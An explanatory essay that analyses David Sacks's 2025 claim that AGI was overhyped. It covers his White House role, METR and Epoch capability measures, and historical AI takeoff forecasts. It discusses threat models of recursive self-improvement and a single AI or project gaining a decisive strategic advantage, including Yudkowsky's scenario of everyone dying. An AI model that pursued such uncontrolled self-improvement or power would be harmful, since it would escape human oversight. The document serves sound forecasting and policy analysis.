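# David Sacks's 2025 case that AGI was not imminent

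## Who was David Sacks, and what was the argument about AGI in 2025?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In 2025 researchers, company heads and officials disagreed about how soon it might arrive and what would happen once it did. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then advising President Donald Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that August, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." "Doomer" was his label for people who expect catastrophe from advanced AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, described the post as widely discussed. Sacks's government role was part of the reason.

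### Sacks and his office

Sacks was chief operating officer of the online payments company PayPal in its early days. He later became a founder and venture investor, and won a national following through the podcast *All-In* (Fortune, 2025). He did much of his investing through Craft Ventures, which he co-founded in 2017. On 5 December 2024, Trump named him White House AI and crypto czar (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024). He started work around Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 and continued to co-host the podcast while in the job.

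The press called Sacks a "czar", but his formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the post was narrower than the nickname suggests. In Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025, Trump gave Sacks and the President's assistants for science and for national security 180 days to write an action plan for American dominance in AI. The same three were to review what agencies had done under President Biden's revoked order on safe AI. The order left the legal authority of departments and their heads intact, so Sacks could draft, recommend and lobby, while the President signed the orders. Sacks's first few proposals for an order against state AI laws failed, and Trump signed one only in December 2025. The office gave Sacks an audience for his views on how near AGI was, but no special authority on that technical question.

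Sacks left his post as White House AI and crypto czar in late March 2026, though accounts differ on the date. The best evidence is his own statement to Bloomberg Television on 26 March that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. An administration official confirmed it the same day to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body of industry and academic experts; The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) dates the council's first appointments to 25 March. Some of the confusion probably arose because a senior adviser told Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* that Sacks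 would also keep his czar's duties. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* later put the departure in May, but Fortune (2026), writing on 22 May, had already placed it in late March.

As a special government employee, Sacks could work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365 and could keep drawing private pay. In September 2025, eight members of Congress asked him whether he had exceeded that limit. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Warren (2025) published, they calculated that he would have reached it by 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft Ventures had said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

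His investments drew more criticism than his calendar did. Citing a government ethics memo, Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings after his appointment, at least $85 million of it his own. He also gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments that he still held, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. According to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*, the *Times* also complained that his public filings gave neither the value of those stakes nor the dates of his sales.

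The White House granted Sacks ethics waivers that let him keep working on policy for these industries. One waiver, dated 5 March 2025 and quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, covered digital asset matters "of general applicability", meaning those that concern the whole industry rather than one named firm. A May 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website objected that the public could not verify the waiver's factual claims because his financial disclosure form was not public. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars in positions at a substantial cost to himself, and that the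 Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His lawyers accused the *Times* of misunderstanding what a special government employee is, but the paper stood by its reporting.

Sacks had stakes in hundreds of AI-linked companies and may well have stood to gain from light regulation. That is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't settle whether his argument about AGI was sound. His evidence consisted of test results, product releases and the observable limits of the models, all of which anyone could examine.

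### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI differ over which kinds of work count and whether AI is measured against an ordinary person or an expert. Two forecasters who expect the same progress will therefore name different dates if one uses a stricter definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field, though definitions of it vary too. CBS News explained it as AI that could outperform humans at every cognitive task, which requires more breadth but a smaller margin.

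A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out the same week as Sacks's post. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. Most writers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation for why it might be quick.

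### Two ways of measuring progress

A single benchmark is a poor way to track progress over years, because it goes out of date once the best models get nearly everything right. Two research organisations have tried to avoid this problem.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced its time horizon in March 2025. METR's researchers gathered tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds' work to many hours'. They timed skilled people on these tasks, or estimated the time where nobody had done one, and then set AI models to the same work. Models succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones, so the researchers fit a falling curve to each model's results:

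p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1 would succeed on 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

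The hour is how long the task takes a human. The model may need only a few minutes, and a long horizon does not mean that it can run unattended for that long. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs, since an employer would have to check everything. In the invented case above, raising the standard to 80% cuts the horizon from an hour to fifteen minutes. The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and a definite way of scoring the result, and they rarely require anyone to know a project's history or negotiate with colleagues. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence of progress in self-contained software work but weaker evidence about law or management. The estimates become less precise at the top of the range because few tasks are long enough to defeat the best models.

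The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) came later, in October 2025, so Sacks could not have consulted it for his post. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, built it to compare models that had never sat the same tests. The method resembles the one examiners use to put different years' papers on one scale. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score is:

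score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score half marks. Epoch estimates all these quantities together from a large table of results, in which models have taken overlapping sets of tests. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B link all three tests.

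The index's scale has no natural zero. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. No score marks AGI. Because the index reduces each model to a single number, two models can get the same score even if one is much better at mathematics and the other at programming. The index also has the flaws of the benchmarks it combines, including that developers tend to train for well-known tests, and it omits whatever those benchmarks don't measure, such as months of work inside a company.

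Both measures are better suited to showing how fast capability is rising than to predicting when AGI will arrive. To get a date from either, a forecaster has to assume the trend will continue and choose the level at which AGI begins. That choice is mostly a judgement about what the tests omit.

### Three positions

One school expected a rapid takeoff, lasting days, weeks or months, with a single project in front. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Once an AI system can do the work of an AI researcher, its owner can run thousands of copies, day and night, to improve its successor. The pace then depends on whether improvements get easier or harder to find. If the first doubling of research ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, fit inside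 two years. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the last, the same ten take more than a century. If progress does accelerate, a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close, which is why the scenario often has a single winner. Sceptics answer that experiments need time and computer chips as well as ideas, and that rivals copy one another quickly.

A second group expected the same transition to take years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined this view in 2018 as the prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's growth rate in modern times, so even a "gradual" transition would be an upheaval. The group reasoned that an AI system able to transform research would be preceded by slightly worse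 systems that were already very useful. Companies would pay for those, and the effects would show in the economy before anything superhuman existed. The argument doesn't require a late start, so someone could hold it in 2025 and still expect the first of those four-year periods to begin before 2030.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took a third view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they accepted that AI could have large effects, but they disagreed about the pace. They distinguished inventing better AI methods from building products and from adopting those products, and argued that adoption moves only as fast as people, firms and laws change. Factory owners who installed electric motors saw little benefit for decades, until they rearranged their buildings and work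 around the new power source. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected the economic transformation to take decades. They expected people to stay in control and to spend more of their work directing and checking AI.

One objection is that chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of users shows little about how much people use a tool or what they have reorganised around it. A harder objection is that an AI company can use its own models for its own research without waiting for hospitals or insurers to change their habits, so slow adoption elsewhere would not by itself prevent a takeoff inside one company. The answer to that objection depends on whether AI research has bottlenecks of its own.

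### How soon and how suddenly

These positions answer two questions that are easy to confuse. One is how soon AGI will arrive, and the other is how suddenly superintelligence will follow it. The change would be soon but gradual if AGI arrived in 2028 and superintelligence in 2036, and late but sudden if AGI arrived in 2050 and superintelligence three months later. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, but they can influence each other. On Christiano's account, a gradual takeoff means that powerful AI appears earlier than it would before a sudden one.

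Whether one company is pulling ahead is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Five evenly matched developers could all reach AGI in the same year, or one could be far ahead of the rest while AGI is still decades away. As Lichtenberg summarises it, Sacks rejected a scenario in which one leading model suddenly sets off a rapid takeoff to AGI and leaves every competitor behind. That scenario combines claims about speed and about who leads, and it places AGI at the end of the takeoff, whereas most writers place it near the beginning. Someone could reject this scenario and still expect AGI by 2030.

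## What did Sacks claim, and on what grounds?

Sacks made his case over about six months in 2025, and his claims grew stronger. In May he said that nobody had evidence for the most alarming forecasts about AI, and by August he said that the evidence contradicted them.

### May 2025: fears without evidence

In *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an episode of the All-In podcast from the end of May, co-host Jason Calacanis brought up a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Sacks called AI "profound and transformative" and accepted mass job loss and a superintelligence beyond human control as legitimate worries, but he objected to the precision of the forecasts. He said nobody could know that half of white-collar jobs would vanish within two years, and he thought people who made such claims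 wanted headlines. He also said that someone might someday misuse AI to make a biological weapon, but that Anthropic had presented the threat as imminent when it wasn't.

Overall, Sacks said, people were hyping these concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". The quotation comes from a machine-made transcript, but Freedom Bunker, a partisan website, has the same wording. He also suspected that the people raising the alarm wanted global regulation of AI.

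A lack of evidence for a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is false. If nobody can know whether mass unemployment will come within two years, nobody can confidently rule it out either. A sceptic can fairly reply that whoever predicts an upheaval bears the burden of proof, especially when new laws depend on the prediction. But deciding who has to make the argument doesn't help us estimate when AGI will arrive.

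### The post of 9 August

Sacks published "A best case scenario for AI?" on X on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* gave its length as 600 words. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks opened by rejecting the "Doomer narratives", which he said were based on a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". He then gave three observations that he took to show the opposite. The leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores. Their developers kept leapfrogging one another with new releases, which he said "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". And the models were specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics and personality, whereas in the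 takeoff story one model would become all-knowing.

Most of the post is about competition. Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing on frontier models and none had a monopoly. He expected a large role for open-source AI, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, which specialists usually call open-weight models. He estimated that these offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. He also expected startups to build specialised products on top of the big general models. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that censors information, and that having several strong companies would make that harder.

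Sacks connected competition with catastrophe by quoting the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of a single dominant AGI. Srinivasan's prediction is about the number of powerful systems and leaves open when they will arrive.

Sacks discussed the nearness of AGI only near the end, when he described the division of labour between people and machines. He wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". In machine learning, an objective function is the quantity that training maximises or minimises, but Sacks seems to have meant, more loosely, that models don't choose their own goals. He argued that a person has to supply the context, write the prompts, check the output and repeat these steps until the result has value. He used Srinivasan's phrase "middle-to-middle", as opposed to "end-to-end",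 to describe how AI works, because people handle the beginning and the end of a job.

He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". This passing comparison was his only verdict on AGI in the post. Later that month, Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* simply that Sacks, like the AI researcher Andrew Ng, had called AGI "overhyped".

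### GPT-5 and a "more normal technology race"

About two weeks later, Sacks brought GPT-5 into his argument in the All-In episode *AI Bubble Pops, Zuck Freezes Hiring, Newsom’s 2028 Surge, Russia/Ukraine Endgame*. AI share prices had just fallen, and the hosts were discussing an MIT study in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed to reach production. Sacks thought the fall was a healthy correction within a continuing boom.

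He traced the inflated hopes to the period after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. He said the dominant belief through 2023 was that AGI was two to three years away, and that optimists and pessimists differed only over whether it would bring utopia or doom. That forecast would put AGI between late 2024 and the end of 2026, so part of the window had already passed when he spoke. Whether the people he called Doomers had forecast AGI that early is a separate question.

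Sacks argued that if a rapid takeoff were under way, the top one or two models would be pulling further ahead of the rest. Instead, he said, performance was clustering and progress was "more evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He said GPT-5's launch had made this clear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised expectations by posting a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. The reviews were mixed, and Sacks thought the test results were too. He added that GPT-5 was progress but had fallen short of "lofty expectations".

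Sacks repeated the points about leapfrogging and specialisation, with small changes. He now said that companies were overtaking one another only "to some degree". He also said that Google had become very good at video and Anthropic at coding, and that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had different personalities.

Sacks concluded that AI was not in a loop of recursive self-improvement and that its development would be "a more normal technology race", in which no leader suddenly reaches AGI, so investors and governments could apply more normal logic to it. His phrase resembles "normal technology", the term used by Princeton's Narayanan and Kapoor, but they were arguing that adoption would be slow, while Sacks was mainly describing rivalry among developers. He came closer to their view when he said that a company can't just tell an AI to be a sales rep and expect it to replace a person, and that the economic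 gains would take a while.

### The November interview

On 3 November the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published *David Sacks* (2025), an interview with Sacks. Going by the chapter list in a16z crypto's *Trump's Tech Czar on Crypto, AI, and American Innovation*, the speakers spent less than three minutes on "When AGI?" before turning to "Polytheistic AI", Srinivasan's idea that there will be many specialised models and no supreme one.

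By then, Sacks and his hosts had new predictions to discuss. StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), a summary and transcript of the conversation, includes a recent statement by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, that AGI was at least a decade away. It also lists Altman's prediction of automated AI researchers by 2028 as an example of the imminent-AGI story that Sacks believed people were reassessing. Sacks's own argument had hardly changed. He said that AI "does not come up with its own objective" and that he had seen no evidence "at this stage" that this was changing.

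### The argument step by step

Sacks never set his case out formally. Put together from his statements between August and November, it runs roughly like this:

1. If one developer's AI had begun a rapid takeoff, its models would be pulling away from everyone else's.
2. The leading models score about the same on benchmarks.
3. Their developers keep overtaking one another.
4. Models are specialising, and none is best at everything.
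5. GPT-5 was an evolutionary step, although many people had expected a breakthrough.
6. Models don't set their own goals, and people have to direct and check them.
7. So no rapid takeoff is under way.
8. So AGI is overhyped.

If steps 1 to 3 are true, step 7 follows, at least for a takeoff with one company in front. A takeoff would produce a widening gap, there is no widening gap, and so there is no takeoff. Step 1 is the weak point, because two companies that sped up together could stay level. A company that kept its best system for internal use also wouldn't show its lead on public benchmarks, and even a takeoff with a single winner would start with a small gap.

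Specialisation among AI models supports Sacks's case less than he suggested. It is evidence against one all-knowing model. But the AI research that would drive a takeoff requires programming and experimental skill, and depends little on a pleasant personality or good video. A model that specialised in coding would be a natural starting point for a takeoff.

Dependence on people bears more directly on AGI, though how much it matters depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter, as Goldman reports it, defines AGI as an autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that standard, a model that people must constantly prompt and check is clearly not AGI. But this describes the models of 2025 and doesn't show how long models will need supervision. To turn step 6 into a forecast, Sacks would have needed a trend, such as how quickly the tasks that people can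 hand over are getting longer.

The biggest gap in the argument is between steps 7 and 8. A takeoff can't start until AI can do AI research, so its absence is to be expected whether that point is two years away or thirty.

The lack of a takeoff by August 2025, which Sacks cites as evidence, should change some forecasts only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a takeoff begins by August, a 30% chance that it begins between then and the end of 2030, and a 60% chance that it begins later or never. Once August passes without a takeoff, the first possibility is ruled out, and the chance of one by the end of 2030 becomes 30/90, or about 33%, down from 40%. The forecaster should be a little less worried, but a one-in-three chance is still too high to justify saying "not soon". The evidence matters much more to a second forecaster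 who had put 80% on a takeoff by August and 10% on the years to 2030, and who would have to drop from 90% to 50%.

The calculation treats August 2025 as a yes-or-no test. Sacks could answer that GPT-5 also showed that progress was slower than people had thought, which would be a reason to push back the later dates too. That is the best way to repair the argument, and it depends on how GPT-5 compared with the earlier trend. Sacks did not estimate the rate of progress or how much more was needed to reach AGI.

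Sacks may have meant only that AGI was overhyped, with people claiming more than the evidence supported. That could be true even if AGI arrives in 2030. His evidence supports this claim much better than the claim that AGI is far away, and this reading is probably closer to what he wrote. He also used a demanding definition of AGI. On the podcast he said that everyone had their own definition, then described the idea as "smarter than human superintelligence", a kind of magic AI that could do everything. Peter Voss, one of the researchers who popularised the term, required only that a system reliably do any cognitive task a competent person can. By that standard AGI could be much nearer.

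### What he granted and what he left out

The post came out two days after GPT-5, but Sacks referred only to "the latest releases of AI models". Cowen named GPT-5 in his comment below the text, saying that he was quite pleased with it but that it didn't support the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. Sacks gave no date or probability for AGI, and he named no future result that would change his mind.

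Sacks acknowledged that AI was still progressing, and praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" across the leading companies. Some critics missed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter under his first name, grouped Sacks with people who say that everyone's models are about the same and aren't improving. Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, called both claims untrue, but Sacks had rejected the second one himself. They disagreed less about the first than Zvi's tone suggests. Zvi agreed that the competition was tighter than one would have expected, though he counted three major labs where Sacks counted five companies.

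Sacks hedged twice in the post, both times about competition. He wrote of the balance among the companies, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." At the end he said there was "no guarantee" that capabilities would stay so widely spread, because a few companies might take over the market once the investment boom ended. Neither hedge concerns when AGI might arrive, and he didn't qualify his opening statement that the Doomers were wrong.

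### Krishnan's stronger claim, and what "imminent" means

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks. In a post on X that Zvi quotes, he called the "notion of imminent AGI" distracting, harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". Sacks had mainly argued against a story about takeoff, whereas Krishnan denied that AGI was near, which is the step that Sacks's evidence supports least. Krishnan said he would write about the subject separately, but by 9 September the only reason Zvi had heard him give for his view was GPT-5.

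Zvi replied that whether Krishnan was right depends on what "imminent" means. If it means within six months, or perhaps a year, Zvi found Krishnan's view reasonable, because GPT-5 gave a good idea of what OpenAI had in preparation. If it means within years rather than decades, as Zvi uses the word, he thought Krishnan was wrong. Zvi's earlier essay on the launch, *GPT-5*, had put "soon" at roughly two to ten years. He thought it crazy to claim to know that AGI wouldn't arrive in that time, and crazier still to have considered it likely in July and then ruled it out in August.

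Ten years is a generous meaning for "imminent", and Krishnan could fairly complain that few people use the word that way. But the word is also a problem for sceptics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in the *New York Times* that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked him on X about a range of four to fifteen years, Marcus answered that they might agree on eight to fifteen, or roughly 2033 to 2040. Zvi regarded that as "pretty imminent". He and Marcus were fairly close on the date but drew opposite conclusions from it.

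At the early end, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was still saying on 31 August that the powerful AI his company expected could be buildable by the end of 2026. The main readings, counted from August 2025, are these:

| Meaning of "imminent" | Window | Who used it, or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| A takeoff has begun | August 2025 | The scenario Sacks rejected |
| Within a year | To August 2026 | Zvi, in the sense on which he found Krishnan reasonable |
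| Within three years | To August 2028 | Clark; also the "two to three years" that Sacks ascribed to the mood of 2023 |
| Within ten years | To August 2035 | Zvi, in his definition of "soon" |

Sacks's observations are strong evidence on the first reading and fairly strong evidence on the second, since a company about to reach AGI would probably have had something more striking to release than GPT-5. They are much weaker evidence about the next three years and very weak evidence about the next ten. The one-year window has closed, so it can be checked directly against the models of 2026. For the longer windows, those models can only show whether the trend is heading toward AGI.

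The three-year reading probably matters most for policy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, argued that people should do much the same things now whether their middle estimate for AGI is six years away or fifteen. But he thought they should change their strategy substantially if the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%.

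## Did the forecasts he called wrong predict a takeoff by 2025?

Sacks named no forecaster in his post, so testing his claim requires working out whose predictions he meant. People had described a rapid takeoff for years, but they disagreed about how fast it would go, how many projects would take part and when it would start. Most of the well-known scenarios gave no date, and those that did pointed to 2027 or later.

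### One project or many

In late 2008 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might set off recursive self-improvement, and that its AI could go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or less, before anyone else caught up. Hanson thought capability came instead from many small innovations, which firms buy, copy and share, so he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no single project outrunning the rest of the world.

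Neither man's argument depended on a date, but Yudkowsky had named one when he was younger. Around 2001 he expected his own small team to build a transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He later declared his writing from that period obsolete. This forecast fits Sacks's description better than anything else here, but it had failed long before GPT-5 and played no part in the 2025 debate.

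Much of the vocabulary for discussing AI takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He argued that whether the leading project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world, depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff. A project two months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a one-week takeoff before the rival began, but the same lead would matter little in a ten-year takeoff. Bostrom therefore expected a single winner if the takeoff was fast and several contenders if it was slow, and thought a moderate one could go either way.

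Bostrom cited surveys of AI researchers whose combined median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. He thought the respondents had put too little weight on later dates. A reader who accepted the book's view of timing would have expected no takeoff by August 2025.

Christiano took the risk of catastrophe seriously, yet in his 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, he expected a gradual takeoff. Sacks was right that some of the Doomer narratives depended on a rapid one, but a person could fear disaster without expecting one model to leap ahead.

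Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) records Yudkowsky's line-by-line comments on Christiano's essay and the conversation that followed. Christiano had described the fast scenario as one where economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't his view, and that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until, quite suddenly, everybody died. If he is right, the months before a takeoff look much like the decades before it, and an ordinary August in 2025 is almost no evidence either way. Sacks could fairly object that nobody can check such a forecast until it is too late to matter, which is a good reason to demand strong arguments for it. But for the same reason, the events of 2025 could hardly have proved it wrong.

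### The forecasts that gave dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) reports that he predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence before the end of the decade. He argued that whichever of the United States and China got there first would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. He was therefore most concerned with the gap between countries, and the fact that five American companies are closely matched doesn't tell us much about that gap.

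Kannegieter argued that 2027 was far too early for AGI. He asked whether language models could reason about unfamiliar problems, whether developers would run out of good training data, and whether anyone knew how to stop models from making things up. He added that AGI could come a decade after 2027 and still be much earlier than surveyed AI researchers expected on average. Some of his examples of what models couldn't do were soon outdated, but he was right to challenge the forecast's assumptions rather than say it had failed, because its date hadn't arrived.

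*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast, came out four months before Sacks's post. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, in stages from mid-2025 onward, with competitors three to nine months behind. The scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

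Sacks may well have had this scenario in mind, since it had reached the White House. Vice President J.D. Vance alluded to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian article based on *Guardian* reporting.

But the scenario contained no takeoff in the summer of 2025. It placed the takeoff two years later. Its chapter for that summer described AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer for their users. People ask them to order a burrito, and the agents check back before buying anything. They are impressive in chosen examples but unreliable in practice, and social media fills up with stories of tasks they have bungled. This is close to Sacks's own account of models that people must prompt and check.

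Even the 2027 date was less definite than the title AI 2027 suggests. A note added in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings" explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Zvi put the scenario's median at 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone than superintelligence.

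*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, appeared in September 2025, about five weeks after Sacks's post. Yudkowsky and Soares were confident that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, but they declined to say when. Sacks can't have been describing their book, but it shows that one of the best-known pessimists still wasn't predicting a date.

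| Forecast | Date | Speed of takeoff | The leader's lead | What it implied for August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | None | Weeks or less | Overwhelming once takeoff begins | Nothing definite |
| Hanson (2008) | None | The whole economy speeds up together | Small | Many competing projects |
| Bostrom (2014) | Even odds by 2040 in the surveys he cited | Left open, with a preference for explosive | Decisive if takeoff is fast | Probably no takeoff yet |
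| Christiano (2018) | None | Years | Probably small | Useful AI and normal economic growth |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | AGI as soon as 2027, superintelligence before the decade is out | At most a few years | Decisive for the first country | Rapid progress, but no AGI |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) | Most likely 2027, with later medians | About a year | Three to nine months | Unreliable agents |
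| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | None | Possibly very fast | Doesn't matter | Nothing definite |

### What Sacks got right

Sacks's description does fit the older idea of one system leaping ahead. Someone who in 2008 pictured a small project overtaking the world would not have expected several large companies to sell similar products for years, with the lead changing every few months. Hanson's picture of many firms copying and improving on each other's work looks more like the industry of 2025. The years of close competition are therefore some evidence for Hanson's side of that debate over Yudkowsky's.

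The similar performance of competing companies' models shouldn't fully convince a reader that the forecasts were wrong. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a takeoff only once an AI could improve itself, and on either man's view companies could have had similarly capable models for years before that point.

Sacks also did well against the newer forecasts on who would lead. *AI 2027* imagined a lead of three to nine months among the top American companies, but when its team checked the predictions, they put the lead at zero to two months. One reader objected in a comment below the grading that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, since different companies were ahead in different areas, and Sacks had said much the same in August.

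Sacks was also right about open-weight models. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed the status of Aschenbrenner's major predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade. The only clear failure was his prediction that open models would fade, whereas Sacks had expected them to play a major role. This is one person's grading, and it is little evidence for or against AGI by 2027, a prediction that still had more than a year to run.

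### Had any forecast fallen due?

None of the dated takeoff forecasts in the table had reached its date by August 2025. Zvi claimed more broadly that "approximately zero people" had a median estimate for AGI of 2025 or earlier, though Anthropic had spoken of the end of 2026. This is his impression of the field rather than a survey result, but it agrees with the published forecasts. It also counts against Sacks's claim that the dominant belief in 2023 was that AGI was two to three years away. Some people in Silicon Valley surely talked that way, but that doesn't mean the people he was criticising held it as their considered forecast.

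Optimists about AI's abilities did get some shorter-term predictions wrong. On 11 March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Two days before the six months ended, Zvi put the true figure at about 40% of all code generated and 20–25% of the code that went into working products. He blamed the miss mainly on slow adoption of new tools, and said that readers should give Anthropic's projections less weight. A commenter replied that Amodei might have meant only code written at Anthropic. If so, the prediction was too vague to test properly.

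*AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, would rise from 72% at the time of publication to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%. Sacks could have cited this in August, and it would have supported his case better than the absence of a takeoff, because the forecast could already be checked and progress had been slower than predicted.

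Some forecasts of slow progress also proved wrong that summer. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians. According to Forecasting Research Institute figures that Zvi quotes, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had given this a 2.3% chance in a 2022 survey, and specialists in the field had given it 8.6%. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both taken the possibility more seriously, although neither thought it likely. Overall, AI had fallen short of some of the forecasts due by August and far exceeded others.

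### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published an assessment of the scenario's predictions for 2025. It compared the pace of events with each numerical prediction and estimated that, overall, events were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed.

That figure depends on how one averages. The group first averaged within categories, then across them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the individual predictions was 75%, and their median was 84%. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The plain average gave that subject nearly half the weight, so the group preferred the lower figure. To its credit, it chose the method that made its scenario look worse, although it was still grading its own predictions.

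The results varied a great deal between subjects:

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

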